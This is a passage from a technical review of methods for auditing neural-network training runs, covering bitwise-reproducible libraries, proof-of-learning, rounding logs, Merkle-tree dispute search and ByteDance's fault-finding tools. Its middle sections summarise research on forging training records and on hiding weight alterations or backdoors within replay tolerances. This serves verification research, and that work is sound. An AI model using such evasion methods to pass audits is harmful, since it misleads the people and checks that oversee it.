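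Open-1B also averages 25.4 on one set of benchmarks, below the 31.9 of OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo 2 1B was trained on ten times as many tokens, and Donaghy and colleagues attribute Open-1B's lower scores to this difference. That is plausible, but they trained on so few tokens partly because the software was slow.

### Cheaper routes

Developers often want matching bits to debug their own runs, and methods with much lower overhead exist for that. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, reported that training could restart from any checkpoint and repeat the following steps exactly. Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for large training runs, has a deterministic mode, and Rhyner and colleagues list its overhead as only 2 percent. The mode is deterministic only while the number and type of GPUs stay the same, and it restricts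 the choice of software. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to one training system that uses this mode, tells users to uninstall a fast attention library and to fix the algorithm by which GPUs communicate.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic kernels for a much larger model. In the attention gradient, each processing unit of the GPU writes to a separate buffer instead of using atomic additions, and a final pass adds up the buffers in a fixed order. The kernels are also batch-invariant, so a token's output does not depend on its position in the batch. For this, DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's standard library for matrix multiplication and mostly gave up a common way of splitting long sums. It recovered the lost speed through other optimizations and reports minimal overhead. DeepSeek built the kernels for debugging and to make training agree with later use of the model, so they do not let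 an auditor replay the run on another company's chips.

CertiSum, the method of Rhyner and colleagues, does work across vendors. AMD's and NVIDIA's chips round intermediate results differently, so CertiSum ensures that these results need no rounding. It uses a 4-bit format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a power-of-two scale. In a small enough common unit, the numbers and their products are all whole numbers. The 32-bit floating-point format can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 exactly. If the absolute values of the products add up to less than that, every partial sum is exact, and the order of addition makes no difference.

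When all blocks have the same scale, each product is at most 12 × 12 = 144 units, so a sum of 4,096 products is at most 589,824 units. Sums can exceed the limit when scales differ widely. CertiSum computes a quick upper bound for each sum, accepts the chip's normal result if the bound is below the limit, and otherwise recomputes the sum exactly. On one collection of web text, 24 bits were enough for 99.2 percent of matrix multiplication results. For attention and most weight gradients, CertiSum skips the check and always uses exact kernels.

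In a test on a model with 8 billion weights, 200 training steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs gave identical losses, weights and optimizer states. With the vendors' own matrix-multiplication software, the losses differed from the first step, typically by about 1 percent and at most by 20 percent. In a separate test on AMD chips, changing the number of GPUs and the division of work every 40 steps did not change any bit of the loss. CertiSum increased the time per step by 11.8 to 60.5 percent for the larger batches tested, and by up to 77.3 percent for the smaller ones.

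This overhead is much lower than Gensyn's, but the demonstration was also much smaller. Each step of the cross-vendor test processed 4,096 tokens on at most four GPUs, compared with 4.7 million tokens on 48 GPUs for Open-1B. Sums are also only part of a training step, and all the other operations still need the same numerical definitions on both vendors' chips.

### What a match proves

If auditors replay every step from the initial weights and all the hashes match, they have shown that the declared data, code and seed produce the released weights. This rules out undisclosed training data and edits to the weights between steps. No rebuild can give stronger evidence that a developer followed the declared recipe.

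A training run can pass the audit even if its recipe is bad. If one of the declared documents is poisoned, the replay trains on it too and still matches the original. The audit establishes which documents the model was trained on, but nobody can inspect all 332 million in the published collection. Donaghy and colleagues therefore overstate what an audit shows when they write that it makes it certain which biases the model may have.

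A replay also repeats any mistakes in the code. In an earlier run, for example, the size of the gradient began to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens, and the team traced this to a mistake in its int8 kernel for the attention gradient. Attention compares a query, computed from one token, with keys computed from others. The kernel was returning a gradient of zero for all the queries, and a scaling factor applied to the queries and keys grew steadily to compensate. The team corrected the kernel and removed the scaling factor from the model.

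An auditor replaying that earlier run would have used the same kernel, obtained the same zeros and found that every hash matched. A curve of the gradient's overall size, a far looser measure than a hash, revealed the fault. Another instability disappeared when the team replaced the int8 layers with bf16 ones, which pointed to the rounding of the weights as the cause. In both cases the team needed to know how training should behave or to have a different implementation for comparison, and an exact copy of the run would have provided neither.

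### A library that trainer and auditor share

The trainer and the auditor both use RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues call proprietary, for every operation in the model. If somebody tampered with it so that it changed the gradients whenever a batch contained certain text, the alteration would be shared, as with Thompson's compiler, and all the hashes would still match. An auditor who lets Gensyn's program compute and compare the hashes has to trust that program as well.

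An Apple laptop does not use NVIDIA's chips, drivers or compilers, so a matching replay on one makes it unlikely that any of these altered the replayed steps. But both machines run Gensyn's mathematical code, so a match does not rule out alterations by that code. Diverse double-compiling relies on a second compiler of independent origin, and the equivalent here would be a second, independently written mathematical library.

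Developers could write a second library from a numerical contract, a public document that specifies the order and rounding of each operation. If RepOps did anything that the contract did not prescribe, the two libraries would produce different hashes for the affected steps. Auditors could run the second library on only a sample of steps, so it would not need to be fast enough for training.

Independent programmers can reproduce a library's output bit for bit without its maker's help. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) used experiments to work out how cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source library for matrix multiplication, orders and rounds its sums. They condensed the rules into a short descriptor and wrote their own version. Its output matched that of cuBLAS bit for bit on three GPU models, except in cases affected by a logical bug they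 discovered in cuBLAS in the process. An audit with a second library could expose hidden faults in the same way.

A contract can also cover several kinds of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that a model's linear layers produced bit-identical outputs on three GPU architectures during inference. Its kernels fix in advance every choice that vendors' libraries make separately for each device.

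An existing reproducible library can serve as a second implementation only if it follows the same rules. *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) presents a library from Microsoft that also aims for the same bits on different machines. It is open source, which removes one objection to RepOps. But two libraries that each give consistent results can still disagree if they add numbers in different orders. The easiest contract to implement independently would require the exact sum, rounded once, as CertiSum does for its matrix multiplications. Only one answer would be correct, so programmers would not have to copy another implementation's order of additions.

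Independent implementations would greatly reduce the risk of a shared alteration but not remove it. For example, both libraries might rely on the same driver. Yang and colleagues note that the driver sometimes produces the final machine code when a program loads, so a driver update can change the bits of a program that nobody has edited.

A second library that followed the contract would also reproduce any fault in it. The zero query gradients may have been such a fault. The team corrected them by rescaling, which suggests that the values were too small for the 8-bit format. If so, and if the contract had prescribed the same rounding, a second library would have returned the same zeros.

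A rebuild with different numerical rules is more likely to expose a fault of this kind. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes rebuilding an Allen Institute for AI model with Google's training software and chips. The original had used PyTorch and GPUs, so a faulty PyTorch kernel would not have carried over to the rebuild. However, the two toolchains round differently, so the team compared results on held-out tests instead of bits, and would have missed a fault too small to affect those results.

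## Proof-of-learning: accepting weights that are close

Most developers train with ordinary software instead of a library like RepOps, so replaying even a short stretch of their training gives slightly different weights. An auditor can still check such a run by accepting any replay that ends close enough to the recorded weights. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the best-known such method.

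Proof-of-learning was designed mainly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. If someone steals a model's weights and claims to have produced them, the real developer can show a record of the training. A company that pays others to do part of its training could also use such records to check their work. In both cases, the method is useful only if forging a record takes at least as much computation as training the model.

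### Logging a run and replaying parts of it

The trainer saves the weights every k steps and records the settings, the examples in each batch and a hash of those examples. The trainer then signs and timestamps the record. A verifier checks it in four steps:

1. The verifier runs a statistical test on the starting weights, to see whether they look like random draws from the declared distribution. Without this test, a thief could start from the stolen weights and record a few more steps.
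2. For each pass through the data, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighboring checkpoints and selects the Q largest moves.
3. For each selected move, the verifier loads the checkpoint Wₜ at its start and repeats the next k steps on the recorded batches, which gives W′ₜ₊ₖ.
4. The verifier accepts the stretch if d(Wₜ₊ₖ, W′ₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ.

The distance d can be the ordinary Euclidean one, which treats each list of n weights as a point in n dimensions:

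d(W, W′) = √((w₁ − w′₁)² + … + (wₙ − w′ₙ)²)

Checking only the largest moves saves work. Jia and colleagues also expected these moves to be the most suspicious, because genuine training updates tend to be small and a jump from one training run to another would be large.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold δ has to be larger than the noise between honest replays and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. To find the lower limit, the verifier replays stretches of an honest run and takes the largest discrepancy. To find the upper limit, the verifier trains two models on the same data with different starting weights and batches, and measures the distance d_ref between them. The threshold must then satisfy

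max d(Wₜ₊ₖ, W′ₜ₊ₖ) < δ < d_ref

Jia and colleagues measured the noise on a small image classifier that took 78,000 steps to train. The error was about 0.1 percent of d_ref when they replayed single steps. It rose to 95.5 percent when they replayed the whole run from the same starting weights and with the same batches, which put the result almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced the whole-run error to 57 percent but slowed training and lowered the model's accuracy by more than a percentage point. The verifier therefore has to return to the recorded weights at every checkpoint, before the noise has grown too much.

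These restarts also limit what the verifier can detect. Each comparison covers only the discrepancy from one stretch, while the trainer's weights carry the effects of all earlier stretches. Suppose an altered library shifts the weights in the same direction in every stretch, each time by slightly less than δ. The verifier would accept every stretch, but after m stretches the total shift could be almost mδ, unless later training undid it. If δ is 0.8 percent of d_ref, 125 such shifts could add up to almost d_ref, the distance between two unrelated models, and a run of 78,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps has 780 stretches.

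### How a forged record stays inside the threshold

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) published the first successful attack in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. A forger who has only the final weights can invent a chain of checkpoints that leads to them, with neighbors less than δ apart, without reproducing the original training. If a replay from one invented checkpoint hardly moves the weights, it also ends within δ of the next checkpoint, so the verifier accepts that step.

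Zhang and colleagues altered the training images, too slightly for a person to notice, so that their gradients almost vanished and the weights barely changed during the replay. In most of the settings they tested, forging a record this way took less time than honest training.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that included all seven inventors of proof-of-learning, replied in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They argued that the attack relied on a lax verifier. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues saved checkpoints only every 100 steps and let the replayed weights differ by 10 percent. The verifier should choose these values, and when Fang and colleagues made both ten times smaller, the attack no longer worked.

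However, Fang and colleagues then found an attack that needs less computation and works against any fixed threshold. The forger again invents closely spaced checkpoints, but declares a learning rate so small that no data could move the weights noticeably. The recorded and replayed moves are then both much smaller than δ, so the difference between them is too. The record passes even if the verifier replays every stretch, although the forger has done no training.

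They also showed that a forger can exploit a verifier that checks only the largest updates. In their experiment, the verifier replayed the five largest updates in each pass through the data. The forger made five large, genuine updates per pass and invented the rest, so the verifier replayed only the genuine ones.

### Stricter thresholds and their limits

Fang and colleagues suggest scaling the threshold to the size of the move. If g is the recorded change in the weights and g′ the replayed one, the verifier accepts the stretch only if

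‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If the replay barely moves, the right-hand side is close to zero and a forged record fails. With α = 1, this rule stopped every attack known at the time.

The rule with α = 1 is still loose. Two moves of equal length pass if the angle between them is less than 60 degrees. At 50 degrees, for example, the difference between them is 85 percent as long as either move. A smaller α would be stricter, but it must still allow for honest noise, which depends on the chip, the library and the stage of training. Fang and colleagues prove that a smallest threshold exists for any desired rate of accepting honest steps, but nobody knows how to calculate it.

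Zhang and colleagues considered a threshold that shrinks as training progresses, but conceded that a forger could then place the later checkpoints closer together. They also suggested a cryptographic proof that the trainer did the computation. Such a proof would be secure but far too slow. Gensyn estimates that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program itself.

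Trainers can make forgery harder by publishing hashes of their data in advance, which prevents them from adjusting the data to suit a check. But Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently prove the method secure, partly because nobody knows whether having the final weights reduces the computation needed to construct a valid path to them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists attack-resistant proof-of-learning as an open problem.

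Proof-of-learning is also meant to stop only forgers who want to avoid the cost of training. A developer who wants to hide an alteration may be willing to spend more than that.

### Checking the declared training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, consider a developer who trained on undisclosed data and submits a false list of training data, however much computation that takes. They call the problem of verifying the list proof-of-training-data and propose several checks.

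One of them is to compute the random seed from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single character of the data then changes the starting weights and the order of the examples. This makes it very hard to find a second dataset that would produce the same weights.

Another check uses the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it and then partly forgets it. For a text x and weights W, the verifier computes

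M(x, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on x

In an honest record, M jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on x. It does not jump at checkpoints that a forger fabricated by interpolation, so this check catches forgeries that pass a fixed distance threshold. The verifier needs to test only about 1 percent of the data, and the new checks together take 1.3 percent of the computation used for training.

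The memorization check cannot reveal undisclosed texts, because the verifier does not know which texts to test. To detect them, the verifier has to replay stretches of training and compare weights. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the recorded and replayed weights by the average distance the weights moved in the original training and the replay, so the tolerance again depends on how far the weights moved.

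They tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about 490 million tokens. In one stretch, they secretly added either 50 percent more text from the declared source or 5 percent more data from a code dataset. Each addition moved the weights noticeably further than in other stretches, and a replay confirmed the mismatch.

Five percent of a stretch is about 25 million tokens, or 0.3 percent of the whole run. Choi and colleagues expect their checks to miss modest additions to a few stretches, because the verifier would have no reason to replay them. A developer could also leave out as much declared data as they secretly add, so that the weights move a normal distance. The memorization check can help here because it gives an upper estimate of the share of declared data left out.

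Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect small edits to the weights or inserted backdoors, which may take far less data than the 25 million tokens in their experiment.

### Recording how numbers were rounded

Removing the noise would be better than tolerating it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) does this by computing each layer's output in a 64-bit format and rounding it to 32 bits. The 64-bit results from different GPUs usually differ only in their last digits, so rounding usually makes them identical.

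The exception is a result close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers. For example, if one GPU computes 2.34499 and another computes 2.34501, rounding to two decimals gives 2.34 on the first and 2.35 on the second. The trainer therefore logs the direction of rounding whenever a result is near a midpoint. If the auditor's result is close to the same midpoint but rounds the other way, the auditor follows the log.

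Srivastava and colleagues used these logs to get identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU: the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuned a 117-million-weight version of GPT-2. When they rounded without using the logs, the weights from different GPUs diverged.

The auditor had to correct only about 25 roundings per step for ResNet-50 and 21 for GPT-2. But the trainer cannot know in advance which roundings the auditor will need, so the logs are much larger than those corrections alone would require. After compression, they took about 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 20 for GPT-2. For ResNet-50, which needed 100 passes through the data, the total comes to about 7.5 terabytes.

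A dishonest trainer could choose which way to round values near midpoints, and n such choices allow up to 2ⁿ different models. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a limited risk because the choices are rare and every resulting model is still trained with the declared data and settings.

Over a full run of ResNet-50, though, 25 choices per step add up to about two million, and changing one last digit early in training can lead to a different model. The trainer could hardly predict the effect of a choice, but could try many and keep the model they liked best. More aggressive rounding may remove this freedom. When Srivastava and colleagues discarded five more bits in their tests, the auditor did not have to correct any roundings.

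### Finding the first disputed step

When honest runs match exactly, a trainer and an auditor can use hashes to find where their runs first differ. Srivastava and colleagues store the hashes in a Merkle tree. Each leaf at the bottom is the hash of one checkpoint, and each entry above is the hash of the two entries below it. The root, the single entry at the top, therefore depends on every checkpoint.

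Suppose that there are eight checkpoints and that the trainer cheated between the fifth and the sixth. The two roots differ, so the parties search for the first mismatch:

1. They compare the entries for checkpoints 1 to 4. These match, so the first difference is in the second half.
2. They compare the entries for checkpoints 5 and 6. These differ, so the first difference is at one of the two.
3. They compare the hashes of checkpoint 5. These match, so the runs first differ at checkpoint 6.

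A judge can settle the dispute by repeating only the training between checkpoints 5 and 6. Each comparison halves the number of candidate steps, so 17 comparisons would be enough for Open-1B's 80,957 steps. An auditor cannot win with a vague accusation, and a trainer who refuses to supply a hash fails the audit.

Gensyn's Verde uses the same idea for customers who give one job to several suppliers. The suppliers send up to about 100 hashes per round instead of halving the run each time, so three rounds could cover a run as long as Open-1B's. They save only a few checkpoints at first, then rerun the disputed stretch to produce more closely spaced ones. Each supplier repeats less than 6 percent of the run with 20 checkpoints per round and about 1 percent with 100, but the additional checkpoints take up more storage.

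Verde then compares the operations within the disputed step. The referee recomputes only the first operation where the suppliers got different results from the same inputs. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so the customer can act as referee.

Verde guarantees the right result if at least one supplier is honest and honest machines produce the same bits. It relies on RepOps for the second condition. An alteration in RepOps itself would cause no dispute, because it would affect all the honest machines in the same way.

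Searching by hashes doesn't work when weights only need to match within a tolerance, because nearly identical checkpoints have unrelated hashes. The parties would have to exchange the weights themselves.

### Reproducing GPU arithmetic on a CPU

Rounding logs and RepOps both require the trainer to change how the model is trained. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a program that lets an auditor reproduce a GPU's ordinary matrix multiplications on a CPU. The program covers the tensor cores of NVIDIA GPUs, the circuits that perform most of these multiplications.

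To work out the rules, they gave the tensor cores sums with a known exact answer. For example, 1 − 1 + 2⁻²⁵ should equal 2⁻²⁵, but an Ampere GPU returned 0, so it must have dropped the small number when lining it up with the larger ones. Similar tests revealed the order of addition. For 16-bit inputs, Ampere GPUs add the first eight products to the running total and then the next eight, while the newer Hopper GPUs add all sixteen together and keep one more bit. A CPU program following these rules matched the GPUs bit for bit in 100,000 multiplications of random 16 × 16 matrices.

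An auditor could use such a program to check for hidden behavior in the chip. If a chip multiplied incorrectly only for certain rare inputs, the tests behind Hawkeye would probably have missed the errors, so the CPU program would not reproduce them. The chip's results and the program's would then differ whenever those inputs occurred. But Badash and colleagues have not yet used Hawkeye to replay a whole model. They would first have to work out the details of other operations, such as attention, and extend the method to training on many GPUs.

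### What a tolerance on weights can detect

If the trainer used ordinary software and kept no rounding logs, an auditor may have to check whether the replayed weights fall within a tolerance of the trainer's. This check can reveal large departures from the recipe, such as skipped training, a switch to another run or a large amount of undeclared data. It can also reveal a faulty tool that moves the weights by more than the noise expected in an honest replay. In each case, the auditor has to replay an affected stretch of training with tools that do not have the same fault.

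Small deliberate changes can pass because the distance between two sets of weights measures the size of a change, not its effect. If someone changes a model's n weights by a small vector Δ of length r, one of the model's outputs changes by about g · Δ, where g is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. When Δ points in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out, and the output typically changes by about ‖g‖r/√n. An attacker who points Δ in the same direction as g changes the output by about ‖g‖r, which is √n times as much.

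For a small image classifier with 270,000 weights, like the one Jia and colleagues used, √n is about 520, and for Open-1B it is about 40,000. These figures are rough because real rounding noise does not point in completely random directions. But they show why an attacker can greatly affect a chosen output with a change to the weights that is no longer than the noise. The attacker would still have this advantage if δ were lowered to just above honest noise.

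## ByteDance's training faults: errors that loss curves hid

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 faults from ByteDance's training jobs. One occurred while the company was training a model for text and images on about a thousand GPUs. After more than 3,000 steps, an alarm went off because the size of the gradient looked wrong. Experienced engineers spent five days repeating the run, switching features on and off and swapping kernels, but made no progress.

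The cause was a race condition in the kernel that computes gradients for the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token. In a race condition, two parts of a program use the same memory in no fixed order, so the result depends on their timing. When certain rare combinations of tokens appeared, the kernel corrupted a few values in the table. This first happened at step 3,080, too late to affect that step's loss. At step 3,081, the loss, then between 4 and 5, differed from that of a correct run by 0.00001.

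Nobody could see such a difference on a plotted curve. The gradient norm (the length of the whole gradient), which engineers also watch, differed by only 0.0000016. By the time the loss curves visibly separated, most of the GPUs were working with corrupted numbers. The symptoms also appeared at different steps and in different layers between reruns, so the engineers looked in the wrong places.

The kernel was part of PyTorch and had contained the bug for seven years. Anyone who rebuilt a model with that kernel could have run into the same fault.

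### Three levels of agreement

Zhou and colleagues distinguish three levels at which two training runs can agree. Behavioral alignment means overall results, such as accuracy or the loss curve, are statistically consistent. Numerical alignment means tensors, the arrays of numbers passed between operations, agree within a tolerance. Bitwise alignment means the tensors are identical. Proof-of-learning also uses a numerical tolerance, but it compares only the weights at checkpoints, not the intermediate results within each step.

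They object to numerical alignment because no single tolerance suits a whole model. A difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in the scores from which a language model picks its next token, but serious in the loss or in a constant that rescales many other numbers. A single tolerance would therefore raise false alarms for some tensors if it were tight and miss real faults in others if it were loose.

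This argument does not rule out a separate tolerance for each tensor. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, present a tool that works this way. It looks for mistakes in the code that divides training among many GPUs, and it measures the tolerances instead of guessing them:

1. TTrace runs one training step of a small model on a single device, where mistakes are less likely.
2. It repeats the step with inputs that differ randomly by about one rounding error. For each tensor, it computes the relative difference ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖ between the two results, which shows how much rounding errors have grown by that point. The tolerance for the tensor comes from this difference.
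3. It runs the same step on many GPUs and reports every tensor that differs from the single-device result by more than its tolerance.

This is far more sensitive than watching the loss. In one example, a program looked up the wrong entries in the embedding table, but its loss took 4,000 steps to differ by 3 percent from the correct run's. TTrace found the bug after one step, in 54 seconds, while finding it from the loss would have taken six hours and 40 minutes. Jiang and colleagues plotted the errors for two bugs, and in both cases the errors were about 100 times as large as ordinary rounding errors.

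A tolerance on a whole tensor can still hide a fault that affects only a few entries, as the race in the embedding kernel did. If a tensor has a million entries of equal size and a fault sets k of them to zero, the relative difference is √(k / 1,000,000). Rounding to bf16 can change a number by up to 0.4 percent, so the tolerance has to be at least about that large. At 0.4 percent, a fault could set 16 entries to zero and still pass.

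### Finding the first bit that differs

OpGuard, the tool that Zhou and colleagues built, compares exact bits instead. It does not require a whole run to be reproducible on any machine, as Open-1B's design does. Two runs only need to agree until the fault occurs. OpGuard compares a suspect run with a reference run in five steps:

1. It fixes the avoidable sources of variation, such as random seeds.
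2. It runs both programs briefly to find the boundaries they share. A boundary is the point where data enters or leaves an operation that belongs to the model itself, such as an attention block.
3. During the full runs, it records a short fingerprint of the tensor at each boundary.
4. It pairs up the boundaries of the two runs in order, leaving out any that have no counterpart.
5. It reports the first pair whose fingerprints differ.

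OpGuard can compare programs that differ internally because it works at these boundaries. If one program merges into a single kernel two operations that the other runs separately, the merged program may not expose the intermediate result, but both programs still produce a final result that can be compared.

The fingerprint is the XOR of all the 32-bit words in a tensor. Each of its bits is 1 if an odd number of words have a 1 in that position. Flipping any single bit in the tensor changes the fingerprint, and random corruption goes unnoticed only about once in 4.3 billion cases. However, the fingerprint stays the same if two rows are swapped or if the same bit flips in two words. Accidental faults seldom do this, but someone could do it deliberately to hide a change, so an auditor would need a cryptographic hash.

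Zhou and colleagues chose XOR because it is fast. In its usual mode, OpGuard makes training take 25 to 45 percent longer. Saving every tensor in full would make training about 3,000 times slower.

A differing bit is evidence of a fault only if the harmless variation is gone. OpGuard separates the two as follows:

| What can vary between runs | How OpGuard treats it |
|---|---|
| Random seeds and the order of the data | Fixes it |
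| Library kernels and their order of addition | Fixes it |
| The order in which GPUs combine their results | Fixes it |
| Timing inside custom or third-party kernels | Leaves it free, and counts any effect on the bits as a fault |

If a chip still gives different bits for the same kernel and the same inputs, the engineers suspect the hardware.

OpGuard flags a custom kernel that uses atomic addition just as it flags a race condition, even if the kernel's results differ only in rounding. Engineers then have to judge whether the difference matters. When they first apply OpGuard to a new model or type of chip, they typically find two to ten harmless differences, for example in padding that the model never uses. They exclude each one with a one-line rule, and Zhou and colleagues report no false alarms in the 20 cases after these exclusions.

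### Results on 20 faults

Zhou and colleagues report all 20 cases in which ByteDance's engineers turned to OpGuard after simpler methods had failed. Each time, OpGuard identified either the faulty operation or the first one that used its output. In 13 cases the two runs differed at step 1, and in three they first differed after more than 3,000 steps.

One of those late faults came from a chip that flipped a bit at step 4,232. The error sent a token to the wrong part of the model, and the program crashed about 30 operations later with a message about mismatched array sizes. Engineers spent 14 days on the problem before they traced it with OpGuard to the operation where the bit flipped.

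TTrace flagged 11 of the 20 faults and narrowed each one down to about 46 kernels on average. Zhou and colleagues also tried DeepLocalize, DeepDiagnosis and DeepFD, three older tools for models trained on a single device. They report that these tools detected two of the 20 faults, but don't give separate results for each tool.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to TTrace, which is designed to use a single-device reference. Only four of the 20 cases had one, so Zhou and colleagues supplied multi-device references for the other 16.

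Some of the 20 cases may not have been errors. Three appear to come from differences in the order of addition: two versions of an optimizer added numbers differently, two network layouts combined results differently, and an attention kernel ran with its deterministic setting off. TTrace missed the attention case. If that kernel varied only in its rounding, TTrace was right to accept it, because it is designed to ignore rounding differences.

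Zhou and colleagues then weakened OpGuard in various ways and counted how often it still pointed to exactly the same operation as the full version:

| Version of OpGuard | Same operation as the full version |
|---|---|
| Tolerance of 0.00001, no control of randomness | 10 of 20 |
| Tolerance of 0.001, no control of randomness | 7 of 20 |
| Sum of each tensor instead of the XOR fingerprint | 14 of 20 |
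| Only 40 boundaries, chosen by hand | 2 of 20 |

The first two rows support the case against tolerances, but they also leave randomness uncontrolled. Bitwise comparison would have failed under that condition too, so part of the loss in accuracy comes from the extra noise. Only the drop from ten to seven is due to the tolerance alone. The table also uses the full version of OpGuard as the standard, so it measures agreement with OpGuard, not with an independent diagnosis.

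The reported time savings need a similar correction. For the embedding fault, Zhou and colleagues compare five days of manual work with 15 minutes using OpGuard. The five days include all the reruns, but the 15 minutes are an engineer's estimate of how long it takes to read OpGuard's output and confirm the cause.

### Searching runs that look healthy

The 20 cases cannot show how many faults never appear in a loss curve, because engineers investigated them only after something had looked wrong. Estimating that number requires looking for faults in runs that seem healthy, as researchers have done for silent data corruption, in which a chip calculates incorrectly without any error signal.

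OpGuard has a separate mode for this that slows training by only about 1 percent. It has found 21 faulty machines, all of which had passed the chipmakers' own health checks. The share of faulty machines that those checks miss can't be calculated from this count, because ByteDance removes the machines that fail them before training starts.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often such errors stay hidden. The researchers monitored ByteDance training jobs for a total of 35 million GPU-hours. One of their checks uses a common memory-saving method, in which the training program discards some intermediate results and recomputes them to calculate the gradient. On a healthy chip, both calculations give the same bits.

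Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, and only three incidents caused a visible failure, such as a NaN (not-a-number) loss. At that average rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. The true rate may be higher, because they checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications to save time.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy one. They used software that gave identical bits on all healthy machines, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware. When they trained a language model from scratch, the faulty machines' loss curves were nearly identical to the healthy machine's, but the weights drifted apart.

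One faulty machine made no errors for the first 450 steps. Its weights then began to drift from the healthy machine's. On most of the faulty machines, the weights drifted at about the same rate, even though some machines made errors far more often than others. The errors seem to set off the drift, and training then amplifies it, as it does after a tiny change to a single weight.

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model on multiple-choice questions. On a set of math problems, the model trained on a healthy machine scored 37.22 percent and the model trained on one faulty machine scored 37.19 percent, but their answers differed on 35 percent of the questions. Changing the random seed on a healthy machine altered 57 percent of the answers. In most cases, then, a faulty chip did no more damage than a different seed.

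In one serious exception, the training loss on one faulty machine jumped near the end of fine-tuning on a reading task, and the resulting model got every question wrong. Other machines had similar jumps earlier and recovered. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, 2026) reports a similar range of effects from errors deliberately inserted into matrix multiplications. Some errors behaved like harmless noise, while others caused brief jumps in the loss or lasting changes to the weights.

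There is less evidence on hidden software faults. Jiang and colleagues ran TTrace on many combinations of settings in current versions of two widely used NVIDIA training libraries, without waiting for a symptom. They found three previously unknown bugs that produced wrong gradients, and NVIDIA confirmed all three. Nobody has measured how common such faults are or how often they leave the loss curve unchanged.

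### A reference without the fault

Bitwise comparison can locate a fault only if the reference run lacks it or behaves differently at that point. In nine of ByteDance's 20 cases, the reference was another run of the same program. Comparing two such runs can reveal a race condition or a faulty chip, because these faults rarely produce the same error twice, but it cannot reveal a change that both runs share, such as one the compiler makes every time.

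For the other 11 cases, the engineers used a reference that differed in some way:

- five had a different setting, such as a feature switched off
- two used an earlier, stable version of the code
- four used a separate training program, with more than 10,000 lines of different code

The last group is encouraging for auditors because it shows that two quite different training programs can agree bit for bit until a fault occurs. But the programs probably shared much of PyTorch and the chipmaker's libraries, and an alteration there could have affected both. A mismatch also does not show which program is wrong, so the engineers had to work that out themselves.

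An outside auditor may be unable to make this comparison, because it requires intermediate results from both runs, the same data and random choices, and hardware that rounds in the same way. Running a smaller copy of the job takes less compute but may not reproduce the fault. In one case, a failure on 1,024 machines disappeared when engineers repeated the job on 512, because the faulty machine was not among them.

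### What a matching loss curve shows

Two training runs can produce different loss curves even when neither has a fault. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, trained a model with the same settings on several network layouts. The layouts changed the order of addition, which alone shifted the loss by several thousandths. Moving from 128 GPUs to 64 changed the loss by more than a faulty GPU did. For an auditor who has only the loss curves, a difference between them is therefore weak evidence of a fault unless the runs used the same setup.

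A matching loss is weak evidence too, because the loss is an average over many tokens. If an altered tool added 5 to the loss on one token in 100,000, a drastic change for those tokens, the average would rise by 0.00005. The shifts from network layout were about 100 times as large.

Even widespread errors may be hard to see in the loss curve. Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the tensor values by 1 or 10 percent during training. At first, the loss differed from an unmodified run's by less than 5 percent, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

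A matching loss curve is evidence against faults that seriously disrupt learning, such as gradients that point the wrong way throughout the model. It provides little evidence about whether the toolchain has made small changes or changes that affect only rare inputs. The gradient norm is a useful second check, and it exposed the missing attention gradients in Gensyn's earlier run. But like the loss, it combines so many numbers that a few wrong ones hardly affect it.

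An auditor can learn much more from the loss by comparing every digit. In ByteDance's first case, the two runs had exactly the same loss at step 3,080 but different losses at step 3,081. If the program stored the loss as a 32-bit number, the smallest possible difference between losses of that size was about 0.0000005, and the actual difference was 21 times as large. A script that compared every digit with the correct run's loss would have detected the difference at that step.

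This check takes almost no work, but it needs a reference run with the same rounding, and it misses errors too small to change the last digit of the loss. When legitimate runs do not match exactly, the auditor has to know how much the loss curves of several accepted runs differ before deciding whether a new one fits.

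## Climate models and MLPerf: testing a new run against a set of accepted runs

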